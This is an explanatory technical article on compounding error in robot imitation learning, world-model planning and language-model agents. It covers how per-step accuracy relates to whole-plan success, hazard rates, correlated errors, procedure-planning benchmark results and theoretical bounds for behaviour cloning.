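# Compounding errors in learned planning and imitation: why whole plans fail when single steps succeed

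## What a rollout is and how its steps depend on each other

In robotics and machine learning, compounding error is the build-up of small mistakes over a long sequence of actions or predictions, where each step starts from the result of the earlier ones. It explains why a robot arm, a driving program or a language model can get nearly every step right and still fail at most long tasks.

Per-step accuracy is the share of single steps that a system gets right, and whole-plan success is the share of complete tasks that end correctly. The relationship between them depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps in a task (written n or H), and on how the result of each step carries over to the next. That result is the state, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens afterwards, such as the positions of a gripper and a cup, or the running total in a long addition. A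 machine seldom has access to the whole state and instead works from an observation, such as a camera image. Writers on robot learning often treat the observation as if it were the state, which does little harm in a first account.

A rollout is a run in which each step starts from the result of the system's own previous steps. Systems in operation work this way, but people usually don't train them or test single steps this way.

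### Three systems that work in steps

To teach a robot arm to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf, a person first steers it through the task a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. Engineers then train a neural network on these pairs of images and actions. The network is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Training a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. The training minimises a quantity called the loss. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists several common choices of loss, including the mean squared error between the network's action and the expert's. For a policy that outputs probabilities, engineers often use −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy π gives a high probability to the action a that the expert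 took in state s. Either way, the loss is an average over separate pairs and doesn't depend on where the network's own action would have led.

Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted from one observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions the network outputs, from the execution horizon, which is the number the robot carries out before the network receives new images. In the paper's main experiments, the network predicts 15 actions and the robot carries out 1 to 15 of them.

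The second system plans with a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, a planner for a small wheeled robot in a corridor might consider the sequence "forward, forward, left, forward". *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the usual way to judge such a candidate. The model is a one-step predictor, ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the action and zₜ is a latent state, a compact list of numbers that stands in for the camera image. To predict where a sequence of H actions leads, the program applies F once for each action, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. It repeats this for many candidate sequences and prefers those predicted to end closest to the goal.

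In model predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first action of the winning sequence, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. This process involves a real rollout in the corridor and imagined rollouts inside the model. The robot measures the state at every step of the real rollout, but each imagined rollout uses only the measurement at its start. When the planner looks 20 steps ahead, 19 of those steps therefore start from a predicted state.

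The third system is a language model that carries out a list of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple version of this job in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one or more words, and the model has to look up their values and add them to a running total. If successive turns name "apple" (12), "chair" (−5) and "river" (30), the right answers are 12, 7 and 37. The task is a simplified version of what an agent does when it books a flight. The agent retrieves a fare or a baggage rule, combines it with what it has so far, and goes on to the next item. Because the prompt supplies both the plan and the facts, the model can fail only in execution. Its most convenient record of the total is its own last answer.

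### Where each step starts

In training, all three systems get correct starting points. The cloned policy learns from states that a competent person reached. *SkipWorld* (2026) points out that world models typically learn to predict the future from true histories, whereas in planning the history includes the model's own predictions. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that somebody else wrote.

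Tests of single steps often work the same way. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of university-style problems, splits each solution into units. In one of its tests, the model receives the original question, all the preceding units and the current sub-question, and has to produce only the next answer. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do step six when steps one to five are correct, but in a rollout the model continues from its own earlier steps, and nobody corrects any errors in them.

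In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) give language models arithmetic procedures in which later lines reuse earlier results. One example takes two inputs, S₁ and S₂, and returns S₇. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 2, and the model makes only one mistake, writing 5 for S₄.

| Line | Correct run | Run with one slip |
|---|---|---|
| S₃ = S₁ + S₂ | 8 | 8 |
| S₄ = S₃ − S₂ | 6 | 5 |
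| S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ | 3 | 2.5 |
| S₆ = S₅ × S₃ | 24 | 20 |
| S₇ = S₆ − S₄ | 18 | 15 |

The model carried out four of the five lines correctly, but the answer is wrong. The error enters the last line twice, through S₆ and directly through S₄, which the model computed three lines earlier.

S₅ = 2.5 is wrong against the reference value of 3 but right as an operation on the model's own earlier values. Panda and colleagues score it as right, as do Sinha and colleagues, whose "step accuracy" measures only whether the model updated the total correctly, whatever the total was before. Per-step accuracy can therefore be measured in two ways. The scorer can supply a correct starting point, or accept the model's own starting point and judge only the update. Either way, the slip in this procedure counts as one wrong line out of five, but the whole task counts as failed when someone scores the final answer.

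An error in arithmetic doesn't make the next step much harder, because a wrong number is about as easy to work with as a right one. Dividing 5 by 2, for example, is hardly harder than dividing 6 by 2. In physical tasks, an error can make the next step harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, in which a small error in the grip leads to observations that the demonstrations never contained, and the policy must then act on them. Skilled demonstrators rarely fumble, so the recordings probably contain few examples of how to recover.

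The general name for this is distribution shift, the difference between the states seen in training and those the system reaches by its own actions. Textbooks often call it covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a cycle in which a deviation takes the learner into less familiar states, where it becomes less accurate and deviates further. How much these errors can grow with the horizon depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous.

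Imagined rollouts have the same weakness. Small errors in a predicted velocity, or in the predicted moment of contact between two objects, can add up until the imagined state no longer resembles anything in the training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a planner, unlike a cloned policy, searches for sequences that score well, so it may pick one because the model's errors raise its score.

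### Two meanings of "open-loop"

The words "open-loop" and "closed-loop" run through this whole literature, and they have two separate uses.

The older use concerns how a system executes actions. In open-loop execution, the system carries out planned actions without using new observations, so each action depends only on the starting state and the time step. In closed-loop execution, the system chooses each action after observing the result of the last. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that crosses a grid towards a star. In still air, the robot takes the same path whether it follows a fixed list of moves or a closed-loop policy. If a gust pushes it upwards, the robot misses the star when following the list, but steers back when following the policy, which has an action for every square.

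Many real systems combine open-loop and closed-loop control. A robot that carries out ten actions from a chunk runs open-loop for those ten, and then the network receives a new observation. MPC computes an open-loop sequence at every step, but the robot uses only the first action before measuring again, so the overall behaviour is closed-loop.

The newer use concerns scoring. Open-loop evaluation compares predicted actions with a recording, and the actions don't affect what happens next. In self-driving research the recording is typically a log of a human driver. At each moment the program proposes a path, the scorer measures how far it lies from the path the human took, and the log continues along the human's route regardless. Closed-loop evaluation lets the program's actions take effect, on a road or in a simulator, and scores what follows. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous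 Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), open-loop evaluation scores a policy on the expert's states, while closed-loop evaluation scores it on the states the policy itself brings about. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) mixes the two. It lets the tested car move freely and simulates what its sensors would receive, but the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and do not react to the car.

A phone agent, a model that operates an app by tapping and typing, is normally closed-loop, since it receives a new screenshot after every tap. But *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes offline tests that score it open-loop. At each step of a recorded session, the scorer shows the agent the recorded screenshot, with a history rebuilt from the recording, and compares the agent's action with the recorded one.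 If the agent picks the wrong icon at step two, step three still shows the screen that the right icon opened. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the agent stays on the recorded path.

The opposite combination, open-loop execution under closed-loop evaluation, is also possible. For example, a robot can carry out a long action chunk without using its cameras, and an experimenter can then check whether the cup is on the shelf.

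Papers use conflicting terms for imagined rollouts. *SkipWorld* uses "closed-loop" when a world model receives its own predictions as input, while *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls much the same procedure an open-loop rollout. "Open-loop" fits the definitions above better because the model receives no new observations of the real world during the rollout.

### What an error does next

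Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre off-centre on the cup. Broadly, three things can happen next, depending on the cup, the table and the policy.

The cup may tip over the edge and break, which ends the task at once. A booking agent makes a similarly fatal error if it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong flight. Other fatal errors are harder to notice. In the running-sum task, if the model gets a total wrong and never revisits it, the model keeps answering, but its final total will be wrong even if it does every later addition correctly.

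The cup may also stay in the gripper but tilt to an angle that no demonstrator used. The task has not failed yet, and a different policy might still complete it. But this policy now receives images unlike those it learned from, so its next action is more likely to be poor, and the one after that may be worse. Closed-loop execution, in which the policy receives a new image at every step, does not by itself prevent this drift, because the policy has not learned how to act on such images.

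The third possibility is that the cup slips back onto the table and stays upright. This state resembles the start of the task, so the arm reaches out again and the error only delays the task by a few seconds. Recovery like this requires an error that can still be undone and a system that observes the result and has a usable response to it. A robot halfway through an open-loop chunk must finish the chunk before it can respond. Language models can recover too. In the running sum, the earlier words are still in the context, so a model could in principle add them up again and replace a wrong total.

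How fast whole-plan success falls as tasks get longer depends on whether errors are fatal, cause drift, or can be recovered from. If every error is fatal and each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. With drift, one slip raises the chance of the next, so a slip that was harmless in itself may cause the task to fail several steps later, and a failure rate measured over the early steps will underestimate the rate over the later ones. A system that recovers reliably can make many errors and still finish most of its tasks.

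Open-loop scoring cannot separate these cases. After an error, the next step starts from the recording, so neither drift nor recovery can appear. The scoring rule may also treat harmless departures as errors. *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes that offline step matching credits only the demonstrated action, even where other actions would have worked. Under the offline rule in *UItron* (2025), another study of screen-operating agents, a task succeeds only if every step matches the recorded sequence exactly, so a detour through a second menu that would have reached the right screen fails the task, just as a wrong payment would.

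## From step accuracy to plan success: the arithmetic

If any error is fatal and each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ, because a share p of the remaining runs survives each step. A plan of twenty steps at 95% accuracy therefore succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the steps differ in accuracy, the plan's chance of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Reliability engineers use the same product for a machine that stops when any one of its parts breaks, and the result can be far lower than the reliability of the worst part.

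Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an aid to intuition, because a real language model's accuracy isn't constant and the model sometimes corrects its own errors.

### The horizon at a given success rate

The formula also works in reverse. To find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, so the horizon is

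H = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69.0 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
| 99.9% | 692.8 | 223.0 | 105.3 |

At 95% accuracy per step, a system has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. Whatever the step accuracy, the task length a system can finish 80% of the time is only about a third of the length it can finish half the time. Ord (2025) applied this ratio to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by treating the task length they finish half the time as a half-life.

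When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), and the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Accuracies of 98%, 99% and 99.5% give horizons of 34, 69 and 138 steps. These gains look smaller and smaller on a chart of step accuracy, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that short-task benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy by one percentage point adds less than one step to the horizon at 90% accuracy, but about 35 steps at 98%.

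To finish a 100-step task nine times out of ten, a system needs a step accuracy of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. Even to finish it half the time, it needs 99.3%.

### Hazard rates

Step accuracy may change during a task. The usual way to describe this is the hazard rate hₜ, the chance of failing at step t given no failure so far. To estimate it, an experimenter divides the number of runs that first fail at step t by the number that had not failed before that step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same definition to a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. An agent that reaches step 20 without making such a claim is recorded as having survived and is not counted after that step.

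The chance of a flawless run of n steps is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

This product is exact whether or not the steps are independent, because each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. It reduces to pⁿ when the hazard rate is 1 − p at every step.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1% at the first step and rises by one percentage point at each step, reaching 10% at the tenth. About 57% of runs will finish. An engineer who tested only the first step would predict 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, by wrongly assuming that the hazard rate stays at 1%. Using the average hazard rate over all ten steps, 5.5%, gives 0.945¹⁰, which is also about 57%.

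### When errors are not independent

Most benchmarks report step accuracy rather than hazard rates, and they average it over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. These averages limit how high or low the chance of a flawless plan can be, but they don't determine it.

Suppose a 20-step task is run 100 times and each step goes wrong in exactly one run, so every step is 99% accurate and there are 20 errors in all. The number of flawless runs can be as low as 80, if each error falls in a different run, or as high as 99, if all 20 errors fall in the same run. If the errors were independent, about 82 runs would be flawless.

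In general, with εₜ = 1 − pₜ for the error rate of step t,

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) ≤ chance of a flawless plan ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The lower limit holds because the share of plans with at least one error can't exceed the sum of the steps' error rates (if that sum is above 1, the limit is zero). The upper limit holds because a flawless plan must get its least accurate step right. Both limits hold however the errors depend on one another. But the range between them can be too wide to help much in deciding whether to deploy a system. For 20 steps at 95% accuracy, it runs from 0% to 95%.

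In the 99% example, the plan success rate under independence is 2 percentage points above the lower limit and 17 below the upper limit. When the error rates add up to well under 1, dependence between errors can therefore raise plan success substantially but can barely lower it.

The direction depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. With step accuracies fixed, positive correlation between errors raises the chance of a flawless plan because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The chance is higher than the product of the step accuracies if each step is more likely to be right after a flawless start than it is on average. A rising hazard rate lowers that chance. When the 20 errors occur in 20 different runs, the first step fails in 1 run out of 100, but by the last step only 81 flawless runs remain and one of those fails, so the hazard rate rises from 1% to 1.2%.

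When one error makes later errors more likely, average step accuracy can give too low an estimate of plan success. Suppose a system errs at 1% of steps until its first mistake and at 50% of steps after it. Over 20 steps its average step accuracy is 94.6%, and raising that to the 20th power gives an estimate of 33% flawless runs. The actual figure is 82%, because the hazard rate stays at 1% and the extra errors all occur in runs that have already failed. If a single error ruins the task, these extra errors lower step accuracy without lowering plan success. But a slip that doesn't itself end the task, such as the tilted cup, can raise the hazard rate for task failure later in the run.

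Errors can also be correlated when nothing changes during a run, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a system has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, and that errors within each task are independent. It completes 20 steps without an error on 98% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Estimating this from its average step accuracy of 94.95% would give only 0.9495²⁰, or 35%.

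The difference is much larger at longer horizons. After 100 steps, the average accuracy gives a success rate of 0.6%, but the real rate is 45%, nearly all of it from easy tasks. This happens because the nth power is a convex function, so the average of the nth powers is at least as large as the nth power of the average.

Pooling these runs would also show the hazard rate falling, from 5% at the first step to 1.3% at the twentieth. This happens because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because the system improves during a run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about published success curves for agents. A single set of results across many tasks can't show whether the hazard rate falls within each task or the tasks simply have different hazard rates. Demographers worked this out decades ago for human mortality.

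### A test on procedure planning

Procedure planning lets us check the formula directly because researchers publish step accuracy and plan success for the same plans. The planner receives a short clip of a starting situation, another of a goal, and the number of steps between them, and has to name the actions in order. *PlanLLM* (Yang, Zhao and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a clip of raw ingredients and a clip of hummus, where the correct plan is to peel the garlic, add garlic and beans to a food crusher, and crush them. Nobody carries out the plan, so the planner's own actions can't cause distribution shift.

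The usual data sets are collections of instructional videos. CrossTask has 2,750 videos of 18 tasks, COIN has 11,827 videos of 180 tasks, and NIV has 150 videos of 5 tasks. Step accuracy, which the field calls "mean accuracy", is the share of positions at which the predicted action matches the recorded one. Plan success, or "success rate", is the share of predicted plans that match the recording at every position.

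Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari (2026), in *ViterbiPlanNet*, retrained several earlier planners under a common protocol, with five random starting points for each, and compared them with their own. ViterbiPlanNet starts with a graph of how often each action follows another in the training videos. For example, "add turkey" might follow "place bottom bread" with probability 0.8. A neural network takes the two clips and scores how well each action fits each position in the plan. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable path through a chain of states, then picks the sequence with the highest product of the network's scores and the graph's probabilities. Training uses a smoothed version of the algorithm, so that the network learns scores that work well with the graph.

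The table sets the published results beside the figure that independent steps would give.

| Data set | Steps (n) | Step accuracy | Step accuracy to the power n | Plan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTask | 3 | 63.1% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| CrossTask | 4 | 57.0% | 10.6% | 24.6% |
| CrossTask | 5 | 53.3% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| CrossTask | 6 | 49.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| COIN | 3 | 50.9% | 13.2% | 34.0% |
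| COIN | 4 | 45.6% | 4.3% | 23.9% |
| COIN | 5 | 39.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% |
| COIN | 6 | 36.0% | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| NIV | 3 | 47.0% | 10.4% | 32.4% |
| NIV | 6 | 45.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |

Plan success is higher than the formula gives in every row, and the ratio between them grows with the number of steps. On CrossTask it rises from about 1.5 at three steps to 7 at six, and on COIN from 2.6 to about 60. Random variation in training is far too small to explain this, as the 90% confidence intervals for plan success are about one percentage point wide or less. *Contrastive Energy Fields for Inference-Time Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (Afham, Reich and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer planner, CEFITO, under the same protocol. CEFITO scores slightly higher on CrossTask and COIN and has the same gap. On three-step CrossTask plans, its step accuracy is 64.1%, from which the formula gives 26%,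 but its plan success is 39.6%.

Long plans still fail much more often than short ones. On CrossTask, each extra step removes about 35% of the remaining successes. On NIV, plan success drops from 32% at three steps to 19% at six, even though step accuracy stays almost the same.

Researchers in this field train a separate model for each plan length, so these rows don't show how one model's success rate changes as plans get longer. Seminara and colleagues tested the ViterbiPlanNet model trained on six-step plans on three-step plans from CrossTask. It got 27.8% right, compared with 38.5% for the model trained on three-step plans. For PlanLLM, the figures were 10.6% and 36.8%. A planner's success rate on three-step plans therefore also depends on the length of the plans it was trained on.

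The averages also hide differences between positions. *Masked Temporal Interpolation Diffusion for Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the planner receives observations of only the start and the goal, so it has no direct visual evidence about the middle. The method therefore gives more weight in training to the steps near the two ends. When Seminara and colleagues also gave ViterbiPlanNet observations of the first three actions, its success on six-step CrossTask plans rose from 10.4% to 18.3%.

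But uneven accuracy can't explain why the formula's figure is too low. Steps with accuracies of 80%, 30% and 80% average 63%, and the cube of 63% is 25%, but the product of the three accuracies is only 19%. If the middle steps are harder, independent errors would produce even fewer correct plans than the table suggests, so the gap between predicted and observed success is wider too.

### Why plan success exceeds the formula

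The most likely explanation is that errors cluster in the same plans, so a plan with one wrong step tends to have others. The published averages are enough to check this. If S is plan success and p is average step accuracy, the average step accuracy of the failed plans is (p − S)/(1 − S). For ViterbiPlanNet's three-step plans on COIN, this is 26%, whereas independent errors would give 43%. On CrossTask, the figures are 40% and 51%.

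One cause is misidentifying the overall task. CEFITO first guesses which task the clips show, such as "grill steak", and then considers only that task's actions. A wrong guess always produces a wrong plan, as Afham and colleagues point out. For three-step plans, the guess is right 92% of the time on CrossTask and 79% on COIN.

To estimate how much of the gap wrong guesses about the task could explain, suppose that a wrong guess makes every step wrong, and that errors are independent when the guess is right. CEFITO's step accuracy of 51.2% on COIN would then be an average of zero for the 21% of plans with a wrong guess and 64% for the rest. Plan success would be 0.79 × 0.64³, or about 21%, compared with 13% from the simple formula and a measured value of 34%. On these assumptions, wrong guesses account for a little over a third of the gap on COIN, and the same calculation gives about a third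 for CrossTask.

Differences in difficulty probably account for some of the rest. When Afham and colleagues gave CEFITO the correct task, three-step success on CrossTask rose from 39.6% to 41.3%. All of that gain must come from the 7.6% of plans for which the classifier had guessed the wrong task, so roughly 22% of those plans succeeded once the planner had the right one. The success rate was about 43% among plans for which the guess had been right, so the misclassified clips were evidently harder to plan for even with the correct task.

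Plan success also depends on how the sequence is chosen. Viterbi decoding selects all the actions together, and a wrong action can bring in others that usually accompany it. Seminara and colleagues tested a version of their network trained without the graph, first alone and then with smoothed Viterbi decoding added at prediction time. On six-step CrossTask plans, adding the decoding raised success from 4.7% to 7.6% but lowered step accuracy from 45.7% to 43.7%. Ranking the two versions by step accuracy would therefore favor the one that gets fewer complete plans right. Even without Viterbi decoding, success was above the 0.9% that independent errors would give, so the decoding method can't be the whole explanation.

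Scoring by position also causes some clustering of errors. If the recording has "add turkey, add lettuce" and the planner reverses them, that counts as two errors. If the planner inserts an unnecessary action at the start, it shifts every later action by one place, and this single mistake may make every position wrong.

The correlation isn't always this strong. *OSEF* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which a system receives a written description of a start and a goal, along with several candidate videos. The system must find the stretch of video that shows the procedure and list the actions. On three-step COIN examples, it finds an acceptable stretch 42.8% of the time and the right actions 70.6% of the time. Those two rates alone would allow joint success anywhere between 13% and 43%. If the two successes were independent, the joint rate would be 30.2%. The measured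 rate is 31.6%, although the scoring adds the small extra condition that both answers match the same annotated example.

### What exact matching leaves out

A plan in the table counts as successful only if it exactly matches one recording. A planner that swaps the order of the turkey and the lettuce fails, even though the sandwich would be fine. Yang and colleagues use the same rule for PlanLLM. It is similar to the offline rule for screen-operating agents, under which a harmless detour counts as a failure.

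In the recordings, more than one plan can connect the same endpoints. To study the variety of ViterbiPlanNet's output, Seminara and colleagues picked out six-step CrossTask sequences that shared their first and last actions but differed in between. Suppose that, for one pair of endpoints, half of the cooks in the videos followed one order, 30% a second and 20% a third. If a cook's order can't be told from the clips, even the best planner can only name the most common one, and it will score 50%. Some of the failures in the table are therefore probably usable plans, but we can't tell how many from the published scores.

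ViterbiPlanNet cannot produce some other plans, even if every score from the network is perfect, because its graph contains only transitions that occurred in training. For six-step plans, the graph covers 93% of the test sequences on CrossTask but only 77% on COIN. Seminara and colleagues attribute the missing sequences mainly to procedures that the training videos never showed.

Several newer evaluations accept more than one answer. Ye and colleagues count a plan as correct if it matches any annotated example with the same description and length. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, instructed to accept valid changes of order and different actions that achieve the required effect. It counts a plan as successful if the plan would reach the goal with every action carried out correctly, so it still leaves out execution errors.

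Looser scoring introduces its own errors. *RECIPE* (2026) trains planners with an automatic reward based on the narration of instructional videos. For the goal of grilling a steak, this reward gave 0.761 to a continuation that restarted a procedure already under way, while a language-model judge gave it 0.067. The paper also tests its judge on 50 reorderings that people had confirmed as workable and 50 that broke a physical or logical requirement. Lenient scoring needs a check like this before a higher score can count as evidence of better plans.

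## Copying an expert when the choices are discrete

Unlike the procedure planners, a cloned policy acts on its own choices, so one mistake may take it to a state that the expert's recordings don't cover. The effect of such mistakes is easiest to calculate when the choices are discrete, such as left, right or straight on, because each choice either matches the expert's or doesn't.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a share ε of the states the expert visits, and the penalty at each step is at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that over H steps the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to εH². This can be much more than the roughly εH we might expect from multiplying the error rate by the number of steps.

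### Where the square comes from

The proof needs to cover a run only up to the policy's first mistake. Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in a given state at a given step. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step t, in a state taken from the expert's runs. The error rate ε is the average of εₜ over the H steps.

Now start the expert and the policy from the same state and give them the same luck, so that the same gusts blow at the same moments. As long as their actions agree they stay in the same state, and it is one that the expert visits. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From there the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 in all. Adding up over the steps gives

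extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1) ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = H × εH = εH².

The εH² has two factors of H because the learner can slip at any of H steps, and each slip can spoil up to H steps. The sum reaches the full εH² only if all the errors fall on the first step. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, about half as much. The extra cost also can't exceed H, the cost of getting every step wrong.

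For example, a robot might walk along a ledge H squares long, beside a ditch it can't get out of. At each square on the ledge, it can step forward or sideways into the ditch. The expert always steps forward, while the cloned policy steps sideways 1% of the time. Each step in the ditch adds a penalty of 1, including the sideways step into it.

| Squares (H) | Chance of falling | Average cost | Limit (εH² or H) | Average cost if each slip cost only 1 |
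|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 33.1% | 7.2 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 37 | 100 | 1 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 114 | 200 | 2 |

Lengthening the ledge from 10 squares to 20 multiplies the average cost by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. On long ledges the growth slows because most runs end in the ditch, so the cost can only grow in proportion to H. The last column is for a ledge with level ground beside it, where the robot loses one step after a mistake and carries on.

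Most real tasks lie between the ditch and the level ground. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) suggests reading the horizon in the bound as an "effective time horizon", based on how long one mistake can propagate. If one wrong action can add at most k to the policy's later cost, a closely related argument limits the total added cost to εHk. With H = 200 steps, an error rate of ε = 1% and k = 5, the limit is 10, compared with 200 for the ditch.

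Suppose the ditch has a ladder. The recordings don't show anyone climbing it, so the robot may stay at the bottom even though it could leave. The bound is the same with or without the ladder. In the DAgger method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), an expert labels the states that the robot itself reaches. This can teach the robot to use a ladder, but it can't help where there is none.

### When only the whole task counts

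Many tasks simply pass or fail. The most that a run can then cost is 1, however early the first mistake comes, and the sum in the proof shrinks to

chance of failure ≤ Σₜ εₜ = εH.

The second column of the table shows this case. The chance of falling is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, or 1 − pⁿ with step accuracy p = 1 − ε and n = H steps. This is below εH, but close to it when εH is small (9.6% against 10% for ten squares).

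This is the same sum of error rates that limited a plan's chance of failure before. Here the error rates are measured on the expert's states, but the limit still holds for the policy's own rollouts despite distribution shift, because a run only leaves the expert's states after a mistake, and any run with a mistake is already counted as a failure. So a policy that disagrees with the expert at 0.1% of the expert's states will fail at most 10% of 100-step tasks that the expert always completes, no matter how badly it behaves in unfamiliar states.

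Writers often cite the quadratic bound without saying what kind of penalty they assume. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training language models to use websites, cites it to explain why cloned agents go wrong. For a web task that passes or fails, the same reasoning gives a bound of only εH. The quadratic bound applies when penalties keep accumulating after the mistake, as they do for a car that keeps driving in the wrong lane.

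### How many demonstrations a learner needs

The bound starts from a known error rate, but in practice an engineer has N demonstrations, and the error rate depends on them. Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic error growth can't show how. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning learns this example perfectly from a single demonstration. The plain ledge has the same weakness, since one walk shows the right action at every square.

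Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well any learner can do with N demonstrations. They assumed a finite number of states, |S|, but did not assume that similar states call for similar actions. The right action in a state may also change from one step to the next, so the learner has to find it separately for each step.

For a deterministic expert, cloning means copying the recorded action wherever there is one, so the learner can err only in a state that no demonstration reached at that step. A state that occurs with probability q is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so on average it adds at most q(1 − q)ᴺ to the error rate, which is never more than about 0.37/N. Summing over all states gives an error rate of at most about |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in εH² gives an expected shortfall in reward of order |S|H²/N.

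Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no learner can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Every learning method has some task with a deterministic expert on which its expected shortfall is of order |S|H²/N, or of order H if that is smaller.

A harder version of the ledge shows why. At every square, the robot meets a sign and must turn left or right, and a wrong turn leads into the ditch. One common sign appears 90% of the time, and 100 rare signs appear 0.1% of the time each. The same sign can call for different turns at different squares. After 1,000 demonstrations, a given rare sign still has a 37% chance of never having appeared at a given square. So on 3.7% of its steps, the robot meets a sign that the demonstrations never showed at that square. It guesses wrong half the time, which makes ε about 1.8%. On a ledge of 20 squares, it falls in 31% of its runs.

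The robot wouldn't learn faster by walking the ledge itself and asking the expert at each sign. It would still see one sign per square, as in a demonstration, and it can't make the rare signs come up. If it falls, it sees fewer signs than it would have in a demonstration, and it learns nothing from being in the ditch. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that their lower limit also holds for learners that query the expert in this way for N episodes, so DAgger and similar methods can't improve on cloning in the worst case. They may still help a great deal in tasks where, unlike here, a mistake can be undone.

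A learner can do better if it knows the exact probability of every change of state, as it might with a very accurate simulator. With this knowledge, a method called MIMIC-MD reduces the shortfall to order |S|H^(3/2)/N for a deterministic expert. It copies the expert in the states that half of the demonstrations cover. For the remaining states, it looks for actions that would make the robot's visits match those in the other half. Even with this knowledge, no learner can guarantee a shortfall below order |S|H/N.

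### When the horizon drops out

Now suppose that a given sign calls for the same turn at every square. A demonstration of 20 squares then gives 20 examples of a single rule. Fifty demonstrations contain 1,000 signs and reduce the error rate to 1.8%, which took 1,000 demonstrations before. A policy can benefit in this way if it uses one network at every step, as nearly all policies do in practice.

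In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) build a general theory around this case. They write Π for the class of policies that training can choose from and |Π| for the number of policies in it. They cap the total reward for a run at R, however long the run is.

A simple version of the argument needs only a few lines. Suppose Π contains the expert's policy, that every policy in it is deterministic, and that training finds one that matches all N demonstrations at every step. Consider a policy that would make at least one mistake in a share x of the expert's runs. It matches N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − x)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−xN). The chance that any policy this bad matches them all is therefore at most |Π|e^(−xN). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for x gives

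x = ln(|Π|/δ) / N.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, x is 1.7%. We can then be 95% sure that the chosen policy gets through at least 98.3% of runs without a mistake, whether the runs have 50 steps or 500. H doesn't appear because we count whole runs. A run without mistakes earns what the expert earns, so the policy's shortfall is at most R times x.

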